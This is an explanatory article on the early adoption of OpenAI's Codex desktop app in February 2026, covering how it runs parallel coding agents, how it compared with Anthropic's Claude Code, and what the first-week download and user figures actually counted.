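# Early adoption and reception of OpenAI's Codex desktop app

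## Codex and Claude Code before February 2026

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a language model like those behind ChatGPT, with tools and instructions that let it read, write, run and test code over many steps. Its main rival is Anthropic's Claude Code. Both started in the first half of 2025 as command-line tools, which programmers use by typing commands in a text window. On 2 February 2026, OpenAI released a desktop app for Codex, at first only for Macs. By then, Claude Code was the tool many programmers talked about, and most of the press treated the app as OpenAI's attempt to catch up.

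### What a coding agent does

Programmers write tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and check the result. Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more. A test places an order for exactly $50 and fails because the shop's code adds a $5 delivery charge. The programmer opens a coding agent in the project's folder and asks it to fix the failing test.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) described what happens after such a request. Software on the programmer's computer assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of tools (the most important one runs commands), a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and finally the request. The model then produces either a message to the user, which ends the job, or a request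 to use a tool.

In the shop example, the model's first output is a request to run the tests. The surrounding software runs them, adds the result to the prompt (expected 0, got 5) and sends everything back to the model. The model then asks to open the file with the delivery rule, and the software adds the file's text to the prompt. The rule reads "more than 50" but should read "50 or more". The model's third request is to change that line, and its fourth is to run the tests again. They pass, and the model produces a closing message. The programmer can then review the diff, which shows the lines the agent added, changed or removed, and keep or discard the change.

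That last step matters because a passing test only shows that the code does what the test checks. When OpenAI released an early version of the agent, it told users to manually review all code the agent wrote before using it (*Introducing Codex*, 2025).

A job with four tool requests is small, and Bolin wrote that an agent may make hundreds in response to one message. Each prompt includes the whole history so far, so the prompts grow until the software has to replace the conversation with a shorter version. The amount of work a coding agent does, which companies measure in tokens (short pieces of text), can therefore rise steeply while the number of users stays the same.

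### What the name "Codex" covers

In February 2026, Gabriel Chua, who works with developers at OpenAI, explained the company's terminology with the formula "Codex = Model + Harness + Surfaces". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), who called the terminology confusing, shared Chua's explanation in *How I think about Codex*. The harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools and carries out its actions; in the shop example, it assembled the prompt and ran the tests. The model and harness together make up the agent. A person uses the agent through a surface, which can be the desktop app, the command line, a code editor or the web.

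Chua added that OpenAI trains its Codex models with the harness in place, so the models learn to call tools and check results. Comparing Codex with Claude Code therefore means comparing two pairs of model and harness, and a good result for one pair does not show whether the model or the harness was responsible.

OpenAI uses the name "Codex" for all of these parts and has also used it for models. In 2021, "Codex" was the model that powered the first GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, as Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) noted when the name came back. Model names from 2025 include codex-1 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Ten days before the app came out, Bolin, writing for OpenAI, defined "Codex" as a suite of products but said he would use the word interchangeably with "Codex CLI", which is only the command-line tool.

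This makes Codex users hard to count. Before the desktop app, there were already many ways to use Codex. The conference organiser AI Engineer, summarising a 2025 talk, listed a code-editor plugin, the command line, cloud tasks started from a phone, requests from the chat program Slack, and code review on GitHub, the site where many programmers store their projects. A person who uses three of these may be counted as one user or three, depending on the method. The Codex harness and models can also be used separately. Bolin noted that users can point the command-line tool at any service that offers the same interface as OpenAI's, so the harness can run without an OpenAI model. OpenAI also sold developers access to a small Codex model, which they could build into their own tools.

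When OpenAI launched the app, it announced that more than a million developers had used Codex in the past month, a figure that covered Codex as a whole. Within hours, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Codex app for macOS to speed up software projects* (2026) reported that more than a million developers had accessed "the LLM", meaning the model GPT-5.2-Codex. That is a different claim, because Codex users could choose other models. The million developers also could not have been users of the new app, because the public could not download it during that month.

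### From the first Claude Code to the Mac app

Anthropic moved first, introducing Claude Code on 24 February 2025 in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. Willison (2025) covered the announcement the same day under the same title. Claude Code was then a "limited research preview", a command-line tool that could search a project, edit files, and write and run tests. Anthropic said that in early testing it had finished some tasks in one pass that would take a person 45 minutes or more. It became generally available in May.

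OpenAI released its answer, Codex CLI, on 16 April 2025. The tool ran on the user's computer and connected to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models over the internet, according to *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent* (Kahn, 2025). It was OpenAI's first significant open-source tool since 2019, and the company set aside $1 million in credits for projects that used it. In *openai/codex*, Willison (2025) wrote, "Looks like their version of Claude Code".

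The web agent, launched on 16 May 2025, instead ran on OpenAI's computers. Users gave it tasks inside ChatGPT, and it carried them out in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections an agent can reach. At launch, the sandbox had no internet access while the agent worked. OpenAI said tasks usually took between 1 and 30 minutes; Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*, described getting a diff back after about 8 to 10. Users could assign several tasks at once but could not correct the agent during a task. Access began with the more expensive ChatGPT plans and reached the $20-a-month Plus plan on 3 June. OpenAI predicted at the time that engineers would come to work mainly by delegating tasks to many agents, and it later built the desktop app around that way of working.

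Sources date Codex differently because it had two launches. OpenAI's announcement of the app dates Codex to April 2025, when the command-line tool appeared. Visual Studio Magazine, writing in May, treated the web agent as the return of Codex.

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI released GPT‑5.2‑Codex, a version of GPT‑5.2 tuned for long coding jobs, such as reworking a large project without losing track of the plan (*Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex*, 2025). Paying ChatGPT users got it on every Codex surface at once. On 2 February 2026, OpenAI said that overall Codex usage had doubled since that release. It did not define "usage", which could mean people, tasks or tokens, and these measures can differ widely.

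The Mac app, which lets a user supervise several agents side by side, followed on Monday 2 February 2026. Some reports give 3 February, and both dates are defensible. *OpenAI launches Codex app* (Nolan, 2026) is time-stamped 1 pm US Eastern time on 2 February. It was then already 3 am on 3 February in Tokyo and 7 am in New Zealand, where *OpenAI unveils Codex macOS app for multi-agent coding* (Mitchell, 2026) is dated Tuesday. In India it was still late on Monday evening, but Republic World's *OpenAI Launches Codex App for Mac* (2026) is dated 3 February because the outlet published it the following afternoon. Its text correctly places the release on Monday.

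### Where the rivals stood in January 2026

Journalists cited Claude Code's revenue more often than any other figure. On 2 December 2025, Anthropic announced that the product had reached $1 billion in "run-rate revenue" in November, six months after general release. Willison (2025) explained in *Anthropic acquires Bun* that this means the current month's revenue would add up to $1 billion if it continued for a year. Claude Code was therefore bringing in roughly $83 million a month and had not yet earned $1 billion in total. Anthropic's run rate for all its products had been $1 billion in January 2025 and $7 billion by October, so Claude Code accounted for about a seventh of the company's revenue.

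OpenAI published no comparable revenue figure for Codex. On launch day it cited the million monthly developers and the doubling since December, and the newsletter Sources' *OpenAI takes aim at Anthropic's coding mojo* reported from the press call that usage had risen twentyfold since August. It is quite possible that Claude Code earned more while Codex had as many users or more, particularly since many people got Codex through a ChatGPT subscription they already paid for.

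The mood among programmers is harder to establish, but a January essay offers some evidence. In *OpenAI Has Some Catching Up to Do*, Dan Shipper, chief executive of Every, which reviews AI tools and makes some of its own, described a dinner for about 20 founders at the company's office. He asked each guest which AI tools they used every day. All but one of the programmers named Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Opus 4.5, and the other preferred Codex. Shipper thought that a month earlier the room would have been split between several tools, and that a year earlier everybody would have been using OpenAI's models.

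This is a small anecdote. Shipper had invited the programmers, who were only part of a group of 20, and the lone Codex user, Naveen Naidu, runs Monologue, one of Every's own products. The comparisons with earlier months are Shipper's guesses about what the same people would have said. He called his audience "a narrow slice of the market", though he added that the same slice had been excited about ChatGPT when it first came out. Shipper still used Codex himself. His essay opens with him hitting his Codex usage limit that morning while building a text editor, the kind of complex, detailed project he thought Codex excelled at.

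Shipper attributed the shift to Anthropic making better choices about whom to build for. He also judged OpenAI's first two agents weaker than Claude Code, partly because the web agent ran on a remote machine and partly because Codex CLI lacked OpenAI's most powerful model. However, Kahn reported that Codex CLI could use o3, which OpenAI then described as its most advanced system, at launch. A month later, OpenAI gave the web agent a version of o3 tuned for programming but made a version of the smaller o4-mini the default in Codex CLI.

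After the launch, Shipper returned to the question of audience when he interviewed OpenAI's Codex team for Every's *How OpenAI’s Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*. He said Codex had long been for professional engineers, while people who wanted to make software just by describing it went to ChatGPT, but that this had changed in the past month or two. By October 2026 he had written a sequel of sorts, "How Codex Happened". The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 introduced it in *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) as an account of Codex's comeback from a low point. The January essay is best read as a description of that low point.

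### How the press framed the launch

Deepa Seetharaman of Reuters wrote that OpenAI was launching the app "in hopes of seizing momentum — and customers — from its rivals". She stated as fact that OpenAI lagged in coding tools and that Anthropic had "dominated" the market. Republic World put "Catch Up" in its headline, but it took much of its text from Reuters, so it adds little as a second opinion. SiliconANGLE wrote more cautiously that Claude Code's rapid adoption "may have prompted" OpenAI to put more resources into Codex. Nolan wrote in Fortune that OpenAI appeared to be trying to strengthen its position among developers, in a competition that also involved Google. She mentioned reports that Anthropic was ahead in sales to large companies and noted that OpenAI disputed some of the data.

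OpenAI's announcement does not mention Anthropic or Claude Code. The company argued that models could now work for hours or days, and that the hard part had become directing and supervising them, which code editors and command-line tools were poorly suited to. This explanation is compatible with a competitive motive, since a company can fix a real problem in its product because a competitor is pulling ahead. On the press call, one reporter remarked that Claude Code was having its "ChatGPT moment", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the app the company's most loved internal product ever. Sources noted that Altman rarely joined such briefings any more.

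Some writers also saw OpenAI and Anthropic competing for people who do not write code. In January Anthropic had released Cowork, which applies Claude Code's abilities to general office work, and Nolan presented the Codex app as a similar move. Willison (2026) observed on launch day that Anthropic had needed a new name to reach these users, whereas OpenAI could probably keep "Codex" for both coders and non-coders.

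The claim that OpenAI was behind rested on Anthropic's revenue and the impressions of people close to the industry. Reuters, Fortune and SiliconANGLE gave no user count for Claude Code to compare with OpenAI's million. At the briefing, OpenAI's leaders cited the example of Peter Steinberger, an independent developer who had built the popular AI tool OpenClaw entirely with Codex and said that switching to it had roughly doubled his productivity. But Nolan noted that Steinberger had also publicly called Anthropic's Claude Opus the best general-purpose agent and recommended it for running OpenClaw.

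## How the app runs several agents at once

OpenAI called the Codex app "a command center for agents". Most of its parts help one person start several coding agents, keep them from interfering with each other and check what they produce. After a few days of preview access, Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing the Codex app* that it was a "solid app" with a nice interface over what Codex CLI could already do. Willison considered proper support for skills and a way to run tasks on a schedule the most notable additions. OpenAI said that people who already used Codex on the command line or in a code editor would find their earlier sessions and settings in the app.

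### Threads and worktrees

The app's sidebar lists projects, which are folders of code, with each project's threads below it. A thread is one conversation with an agent, usually about one task. Willison's screenshot shows three threads under shot-scraper, a tool he wrote. One checks the tests, one documents the tool and one runs a test command. The user can move between threads while the agents keep working.

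Suppose the owner of the online shop from the previous section wants three changes. The owner asks one agent to make the shop's code count money in cents instead of dollars, which avoids rounding errors. A gift-wrap agent will add gift wrapping for $4, and a members agent will give the shop's members free delivery on orders of any size.

If all three agents worked in the same folder, they would soon interfere with one another. The cents agent edits files one at a time, so for a while half the shop's code uses dollars and half uses cents. If the gift-wrap agent runs the tests at that moment, they fail for reasons unrelated to gift wrapping, and the agent may start trying to fix the unfinished conversion. Two agents could also save different versions of the same file, and the later version would overwrite the earlier one.

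The app avoids this with worktrees, a feature of Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code. Git saves each version as a commit. Developers can keep separate lines of commits, called branches, so that unfinished work stays apart from the main version. A worktree is an extra copy of the project's files that shares this recorded history.

According to OpenAI's guide *Worktrees*, the user opens a new thread, selects "Worktree" under the text box, picks a starting branch and submits the request. The app then creates a copy of the project in its own folder, where the agent works. If the starting branch has uncommitted edits, the app copies those too. Doing this three times creates three separate copies and leaves the original folder, which the app calls "Local", unchanged.

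Developers could already create worktrees with Git commands, so the app mainly saved them from learning how. In *OpenAI's New Codex App Is Gold for Senior Engineers*, Shipper and Parrott (2026) collected launch-day verdicts from four people at Every. The least enthusiastic, Kieran Klaassen, still found the parallel work "especially useful if you don't want to understand worktrees".

Worktrees can take up a lot of disk space because each one needs its own copy of the project's files and of any outside code the project depends on. The app therefore deletes worktrees after a while, first saving a snapshot that the user can restore. When a user moves work between a worktree and the original folder, the app does not move files that developers have told Git to ignore, which often contain passwords and local settings. At launch, users also could not move a conversation from one worktree to another,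 so they had to open a new thread and repeat the request.

Shipper and Parrott also described starting a task in the app and then moving it to OpenAI's servers. Andrey Galko, Every's engineering lead, called this link between cloud and computer "genuinely cool", though the review mentioned limits to it.

### Reviewing and merging three changes

When an agent finishes, the owner opens its thread and reads the diff. The owner can comment on a line to give the agent a new instruction, or edit the file by hand in a code editor. In the gift-wrap thread, the owner might notice that the agent's code also charges for wrapping gift cards sent by email. Commenting on the line that adds the charge should produce a corrected diff.

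Reviewing diffs does not get faster when more agents run. Three agents can produce three diffs in the time the owner needs to read one, and "when diff reviews feel like homework" was one of the topics in Every's review. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, described a more serious strain, with people who ran many agents napping during the day and having trouble sleeping. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him in a March 2026 round-up, *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5*. These are anecdotes from keen users of several tools, but they suggest that the supervisor's attention is a tighter limit than the number of agents available.

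Once satisfied, the owner has to combine the three changes, and the launch version offered two ways to do so. With "Create branch here", the owner turns a worktree into a branch, saves the work as a commit, uploads it to GitHub and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge that colleagues can review. Git allows a branch to be open in only one place at a time, so the owner cannot also open it in the original folder.

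The other route, "Sync with local", brings the changes into the original folder. It helps when the shop's software can run in only one place. The owner then chooses between two methods:

- **Apply** works out what changed in the worktree since the last commit the two copies share, and adds only those changes.
- **Overwrite** makes the folder match the worktree, including its history of commits.

OpenAI renamed "Sync" to "Handoff" in version 26.203, according to its *Codex changelog* (2026), evidently because the first name was unclear. The app's version numbers seem to contain the release date, which would put the change on 3 February, the day after launch.

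The worktrees could not prevent the two agents' changes from conflicting. The original rule gave free delivery if the order total was at least 50. The cents agent changed 50 to 5,000. The members agent, working in its own copy, kept the 50 and added "or the customer is a member". The owner merges the cents conversion without trouble, but Git stops when the owner merges the members' change, because the two agents edited the same line differently. The owner then has to decide what the line should be. The correct version combines both edits, giving free delivery if the total is at least 5,000 or the customer is a member.

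Worktrees only postpone a conflict like this until the merge. OpenAI warns in its guide that a worktree's changes may conflict with what is already in the original folder, for example after the user has tested another worktree there, and recommends Overwrite. Overwriting works for testing one change at a time, but if the shop's owner used it to combine changes, the second sync would remove the first agent's work from the folder.

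The owner could also ask an agent to resolve the conflict, a task that suits an agent because it can read both versions and run the tests afterwards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, praised his own company's product as "so good at the toil" in a post that Mowshowitz quoted, and gave merge conflicts as his first example.

The gift-wrapping change is more dangerous because no two agents edited the same line, so Git merges everything without a warning. The gift-wrap agent put its code in a new file, where it adds 4 to the order total. In the agent's worktree the total was in dollars, so a $48 order correctly became $52. After the merge the total is in cents, so the same code turns 4,800 into 4,804 and the customer pays four cents for gift wrapping. The agent's test still passes because it checks that 48 plus wrapping makes 52, without specifying a unit.

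Only a test that runs a complete order, or a person who remembers both diffs, would catch this. Parallel agents are therefore safest on largely unrelated tasks. The shop's owner should have finished the conversion to cents before starting the other two tasks.

### Skills and automations

A skill could have made the gift-wrapping mistake less likely. Skills are folders containing a file of instructions and, if needed, scripts and reference material. The shop's owner could use one to tell every agent to count money in cents and test a complete order before finishing. The user can tell the agent to use a particular skill or let it choose one that fits the task.

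OpenAI had already added skills to the command-line tool and the code-editor extension in December 2025, according to its changelog. The app added a page for browsing, creating and managing them. Willison used it to make a skill that explains shot-scraper. The agent followed a built-in skill for writing skills, read shot-scraper's documentation, drafted the instructions with a short reference sheet, and checked that the result was valid.

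OpenAI supplied a library of ready-made skills. Some turn designs made in Figma into code, publish websites or edit spreadsheets, which takes Codex beyond programming. The company said it had built hundreds for its own use, including some for monitoring model training.

An automation combines instructions and optional skills with a schedule. Each morning, for example, an agent could sort new bug reports or summarise the tests that failed overnight. The results go into a review queue, where the user can read them and continue the work. If the project uses Git, each automation runs in its own background worktree without changing the user's files. Otherwise it runs directly in the project folder, so an unattended agent can change the only copy of the user's files.

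At launch, automations ran only while the computer was on. Willison pointed out this limit and found that the app stores the automations' schedules, runs and queue in a small database on the user's machine. Codex had been able to run ordinary tasks on OpenAI's servers since May 2025, and OpenAI said it was working on cloud-based triggers for automations as well.

OpenAI's *Codex for almost everything*, a later announcement, introduced automations that return to an existing thread, so the agent keeps the context of earlier work. Codex could now also schedule future tasks for itself. OpenAI's *Codex app features*, a guide to a later version, describes a setting that keeps the computer awake while an agent is working.

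### Steering and personalities

OpenAI added steering to the app in version 26.205, three days after launch and on the same day as the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Steering lets a user send new directions while the agent is working. If the shop's owner notices that the gift-wrap agent is counting in dollars, a steering message can correct it before it writes any more code. Without steering, the message waits in a queue until the agent finishes its turn.

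OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) told users to turn steering on under Settings > General > Follow-up behavior. A few days later, version 26.208 made queuing the default, so users who never opened the settings might type a correction and find that the agent had carried on regardless. Later in February, OpenAI let users reorder queued messages by dragging them. Every's launch-day review, written before steering arrived, listed "interruption handling" among the things it assessed.

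Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code use, summarised by Mowshowitz, offers some evidence that interrupting matters. New users let the agent proceed without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40% and also interrupted more often. The experienced users seem to have stopped checking every step and instead watched the agent, stepping in when something looked wrong. The study did not look at Codex, but a person running three agents has even more reason to work this way.

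The app also offered a choice of two personalities, one terse and practical, the other chattier and more empathetic. OpenAI said the choice did not affect what Codex could do, and it was also available on the command line and in code editors. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI launches new Mac app for powerful AI agent* (2026) suggested some developers might prefer something neutral. The same article described a new planning mode, in which Codex can read the project but not change it. Planning probably matters more than tone to someone running several agents, because correcting a plan is much quicker than correcting a finished diff.

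### The racing game

To demonstrate a long task, OpenAI had Codex build a racing game called Voxel Velocity, in which one player races seven computer-controlled drivers on eight tracks. Codex had one skill for developing web games and another for generating images, and it tested the game by playing it. OpenAI said the agent worked independently, using more than 7 million tokens "with just one initial user prompt".

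After the initial prompt, OpenAI kept sending follow-ups chosen at random from a list of ten. One told the agent to play the game, find missing features, add a few and fix any bugs it noticed. The initial prompt was long and precise, even in the summary that OpenAI published. It specified how long each speed boost should last (0.7, 1.1 or 1.5 seconds) and how long a player could lose control after being hit.

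OpenAI's description is accurate, but a reader could easily miss that the agent received more than one request. OpenAI sent follow-ups telling it to keep working and how to check the result. These contained no new design ideas, so the agent had to work out what to improve. OpenAI did not say how many follow-ups it sent. It published earlier versions of the game alongside the final one, so anyone could play them and judge how much the extra work had achieved.

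Three days later the company repeated the demonstration with GPT-5.3-Codex, which built a second version of the racing game and a diving game. The follow-up prompts were again generic, such as "fix the bug" and "improve the game". Both demonstrations concern how long an agent can keep working, and offer little evidence about the app's main selling point, running several agents at once. OpenAI published no comparable test of agents working in parallel and merging their results.

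### Who the app suited

Every's *Vibe Check* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had "nailed the interface" but that the app was "built for hardcore engineering." Dan Shipper said it was the first graphical program for coding with agents that felt like a step forward. He had been doing 80% of his work in Claude Code and 20% in Codex, and the app led him to split it evenly. He still went back to Claude Code for speed and for work on how a product feels to its users.

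Naveen Naidu, the only Codex user at Shipper's January dinner, was more enthusiastic and said he was now "just living in the Codex app". Shipper's case is more telling, because he moved work away from the rival product, while Naidu already used Codex in another form. Klaassen objected to the whole approach. He thought the future lay in handing tasks to agents and trusting them, as he already did with Claude Code, and that a graphical interface was a step backward.

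These verdicts are somewhat at odds with the hope of reaching people who do not write code, although Nolan reported that OpenAI designed the app to be more intuitive than earlier versions of Codex. The people at Every liked it, but they build software for a living, and they recommended it to senior engineers. The worked example above helps explain why, since the app hides the commands for creating a worktree but the user still has to understand branches, read diffs and decide what to do when two changes conflict.

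Other early users were also programmers. Solt's *Codex App*, an undated first look for iPhone and Mac developers, called the app "the missing IDE layer for the Codex CLI". (An IDE is a code editor with tools for running and testing programs.) The developer straydusk posted *Codex Desktop App Release* the day after launch. According to a short summary of the post, straydusk found the app useful but didn't believe the hype, and ran it alongside Claude Code. Sam Altman, who had an obvious interest in praising the app, said he had finished a "fairly large project" in it without opening his code editor.

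The first version worked only on Macs because OpenAI needed more time to build a secure sandbox for Windows. OpenAI built the app with Electron, which packages a web application as a desktop program and makes it easier to support other systems later. Some developers disliked this choice because Electron programs often use more memory than those written specifically for the Mac.

OpenAI's changelog gives a fair idea of what went wrong in February. Version 26.205 fixed flickering. The next version removed a limit on the total size of diffs in the review panel, which must have been a nuisance for anyone reviewing a large change. Later updates dealt with threads that jumped around, a jittery sidebar and poor scrolling in long conversations. Version 26.228 fixed a fault that could stop a conversation from updating on screen while Codex was still replying. That is a serious bug in an app for supervising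 agents, because a working agent can look stalled. The changelog does not record how many people had these problems, but OpenAI was releasing fixes every few days.

### What Claude Code offered at the time

Most of the app's parts had an equivalent in Claude Code, and several of the Claude Code versions were older. The Claude Code dates below come from Anthropic's (2026) changelog, except the one for scheduled tasks, which Mowshowitz listed among recent upgrades in March.

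| Feature | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Steering during a task | In the app from 5 February 2026 | 13 May 2025; queued messages from 21 April 2025 |
| Choice of response style | Two personalities at the app's launch | Output styles, 14 August 2025 |
| Skills | Command line and code editors in December 2025, then the app | In place by January 2026 |
| Agents that start or message other agents | Tools for this in Codex CLI from January 2026 | Custom subagents, 24 July 2025; agent teams, 5 February 2026 |
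| Built-in worktrees | In the app at launch | Command line, 19 February 2026 |
| Scheduled tasks | In the app at launch | By March 2026 |

Claude Code users could steer their agent almost nine months before Codex app users could. The Codex app was ahead on scheduling. It also had worktrees 17 days before Anthropic added a command-line option for them, but the version of Claude Code in Anthropic's desktop app, available since November 2025, could already give each session its own worktree. OpenAI's advantage was in presentation. It had built a whole app around supervising parallel work, and experienced Claude Code users found it pleasant enough to switch for part of the day.

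In the Codex app as launched, the user divides up the work, reads each agent's result and merges the results. In Anthropic's agent teams, released three days after the app, one Claude Code agent leads, and the others work from a shared task list and can discuss their findings with each other. The user can also talk to any of them directly. Claude Code's older subagents could only report back to the agent that started them.

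In principle, a team could have avoided the gift-wrapping mistake, since the agent converting the shop to cents could have told the others about the change. Mowshowitz relayed reports that teams worked very well but were expensive, because each member uses its own tokens. Teams were also experimental, and users had to turn them on in a settings file, whereas worktrees in the Codex app were a menu option.

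The two desktop products later grew more alike. In April 2026 Anthropic redesigned the Claude Code part of its app, with a sidebar that lists all active and recent sessions and can group them by project, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Rebuilds Claude Code Desktop App Around Parallel Sessions* (2026). It also added side chats, which let users ask about a running task without adding the question to the main conversation. By September, according to Anthropic's *Desktop application* guide, users could comment on individual lines of a diff and correct Claude mid-task, much as they could in the Codex app.

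## What the first-week figures counted

Between 2 and 10 February 2026, OpenAI and Sam Altman released several figures about Codex. Some counted downloads of the new Mac app, one counted developers who had used Codex in any form, and two gave percentage growth without a starting number. None counted the app's active users, so no published count supports the claim that the app gained a million of them within a week. However, Codex as a whole probably did pass a million weekly users at about that time.

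### The figures in order

| Period | Figure | What it counted | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month before launch | More than 1 million | Developers who used Codex on any surface | OpenAI's launch announcement, 2 February |
| First day | More than 200,000 | People who downloaded the app | Altman on X |
| Launch to about 4 February | 500,000 | Downloads of the app | Altman on X |
| Roughly the week to 6 February | About 50% | Growth of Codex, unit unclear | Altman's message to staff |
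| First week | More than 1 million | People who downloaded the app | Altman on X, 9 or 10 February |
| First week | "60+%" | Growth in users of Codex on any surface | The same post |

Altman announced the first-day downloads in a post that was mostly about how Codex had left him feeling "a little useless", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *Codex Gains Early Traction as OpenAI Pushes Agent-Led Coding*. He gave the 500,000 figure in a long complaint about Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, in which he also wrote that OpenAI was enjoying "watching so many people switch to Codex". A download does not show that someone switched, since a person can install the app and keep using Claude Code.

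The one-million milestone came after the first weekend. eWeek's *1M Downloads Later, OpenAI Hints Codex’s Free Ride Won’t Last* (2026) quoted the post: "More than 1 million people downloaded Codex App in the first week." The three milestones imply about 200,000 downloads on the first day, 150,000 a day over the next two and 125,000 a day over the last four. These rates are rough because two of the milestones are minimums, but interest seems to have faded only slowly after launch day.

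The growth figures are harder to interpret. Altman gave the lower one to employees in a Slack message that CNBC obtained. Business Today (2026) dated the message to 6 February, four days after the app came out. Tech Digest, drawing on Reuters copy, wrote that Codex had grown by about 50% in the past week and that Reuters could not verify CNBC's account. The unit is unclear, as it is for the doubling of usage that OpenAI announced at launch.

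Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT's Monthly Growth Again Tops 10%* reported that "usage" had risen 50% in the week since the model GPT-5.3-Codex came out on 5 February. The model had been out for only a day if Altman wrote on 6 February, and for only four days when CNBC published its story on 9 February, so the figure can't cover a week since its release. A week ending on 6 February would have begun on 30 January, before the app or the model was released.

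Altman was more specific in a public post, reporting "60+% growth in overall Codex user last week!" The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* treated this as confirmation of the 50% figure. The two are compatible if both count users, because Altman's figure covers a slightly later week that includes the first weekend. But Altman did not say whether he meant daily, weekly or monthly users, and neither percentage gives a total without a starting number.

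### Downloads, monthly users and weekly users

The first-week download total would include people who never opened the app and people who had already deleted it. It is also unclear whether OpenAI was counting people or downloads. Altman wrote that a million people had downloaded the app, whereas Fast Company Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's fast-growing Codex* reported, citing OpenAI, that it had been downloaded more than a million times. Someone who installed it on a Mac at work and another at home would be one person but two downloads, and neither source explains how OpenAI treated such cases.

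A monthly user has used a product at least once in a month, and a weekly user at least once in a week. A product's monthly count is therefore at least as high as its count for any week in that month. The monthly count also includes occasional users. For example, a developer who tried Codex on 10 January and did not return is among OpenAI's million for the month, but would not be in a weekly count taken at the app's release.

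Both counts also depend on what qualifies as use. Asking an agent to fix a test presumably does, but it is less clear whether opening the app is enough, or whether an automation that runs every morning makes its owner active if the owner never reads the results. OpenAI's early statements did not define use. The problem remained in July, when 凤凰网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) complained that OpenAI was by then announcing "active users" of Codex and a second product together, without giving the period or the qualifying action.

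Counting people who use Codex on several surfaces is less of a problem, because subscribers have one ChatGPT login for all of them. OpenAI could therefore count such a person once, although someone with separate work and home accounts might still appear twice. The app had no Windows version until 4 March, so a developer with only a Windows computer could use Codex heavily in February without being an app user.

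Five imaginary people show how much the counts can differ:

| Person | Developers in the month before launch | App downloads, first week | Weekly users of all Codex, first week | Weekly users of the app, first week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana used Codex CLI throughout January, then moved to the app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben uses Codex in a code editor on Windows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla tried Codex once in January and gave up | Yes | No | No | No |
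| Dinesh is new, downloads the app and never opens it | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ewa is new and tries Codex on the web | No | No | Yes | No |

Ana appears in all four columns but doesn't add to Altman's 60% growth figure, because she already used Codex. Ewa adds to it without downloading anything. Dinesh counts only toward the app's million downloads. A developer who ran OpenAI's open-source command-line tool with another company's model might not appear in any of the counts.

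A weekly count was less informative than usual while the app was so new. Companies like weekly figures because they give some sign of whether people return, but in the first seven days anyone who had tried the app even once was a weekly user. A count would have mixed people who had moved their work into the app with people who had looked around for five minutes.

### How a million downloads became a million users

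OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that a million developers had used Codex "in the past month", but within days other publications were loosening or dropping the time limit. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East changed it to "recent months", which could cover a much longer period. By 5 February, an article about GPT-5.3-Codex, excerpted in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex thinks deeper and wider about coding work*, described Codex as reaching "over 1 million developers" without giving a period, which makes the figure sound like the number of current users.

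The download milestone came a few days later and was also one million. eWeek reported it correctly but began its next sentence with "The rapid surge in users". LatestLY combined Altman's two figures in one sentence, saying that the app had passed a million downloads and "drove" 60% user growth. Readers of either outlet could easily conclude that a million people were using the app, though neither wrote that. Zvi Mowshowitz kept to downloads in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, writing that the app "quickly picked up a million downloads".

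A third figure of about a million came a few weeks after launch, when OpenAI told Fast Company Middle East that more than a million developers and others used Codex at least once a week. That count combined the cloud, the app and the command line, and the magazine gave the app's downloads separately. The claim of a million active users within a week most likely mixes the two figures, taking the one-week period from the downloads and the active users from the weekly count for all of Codex.

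A more careful version of the claim is that Codex as a whole had just over a million weekly users on 5 February. This figure appears in secondary accounts, but no known post from OpenAI or its staff supports it. It may come from the article excerpted by Briefly, which gives the same date and number. If so, somebody added "weekly", since the excerpt mentions only developers whom Codex had "reached". The figure could still be roughly correct.

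### Estimating Codex's users at launch

OpenAI did not give a weekly user total on launch day, but it later published enough to estimate one. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2 June 2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users, "up more than 6x since the launch of the desktop app". Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) gives the same two numbers, but OpenAI had shared its report with Axios, so this is not an independent measurement.

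Dividing 5 million by 6 gives about 0.83 million weekly users at launch. If Altman's 60% growth figure also referred to weekly users and started from that level, the total a week later was about 1.33 million (0.83 million × 1.6).

"More than" appears in both of OpenAI's numbers, and the two pull in opposite directions. A true figure above 5 million would raise the estimate, while growth of more than six times would lower it. Assuming that OpenAI would have said "more than 6 million" or "more than 7x" if it could, the possible range is:

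| Case | Calculation | Weekly users at launch | After 60% growth | Growth needed to reach 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 million ÷ 7 | 0.71 million | 1.14 million | 40% |
| Middle | 5 million ÷ 6 | 0.83 million | 1.33 million | 20% |
| High | 6 million ÷ 6 | 1.00 million | 1.60 million | None |

Even in the low case, Codex passes a million by the end of the first week. With steady growth over the seven days, it would have passed a million on about 5 February in the middle case, the date in the secondary accounts, and on about 7 February in the low case. Growth was probably not steady, because the app launched on Monday and a new model followed on Thursday, so the match with 5 February makes the figure believable but doesn't confirm it.

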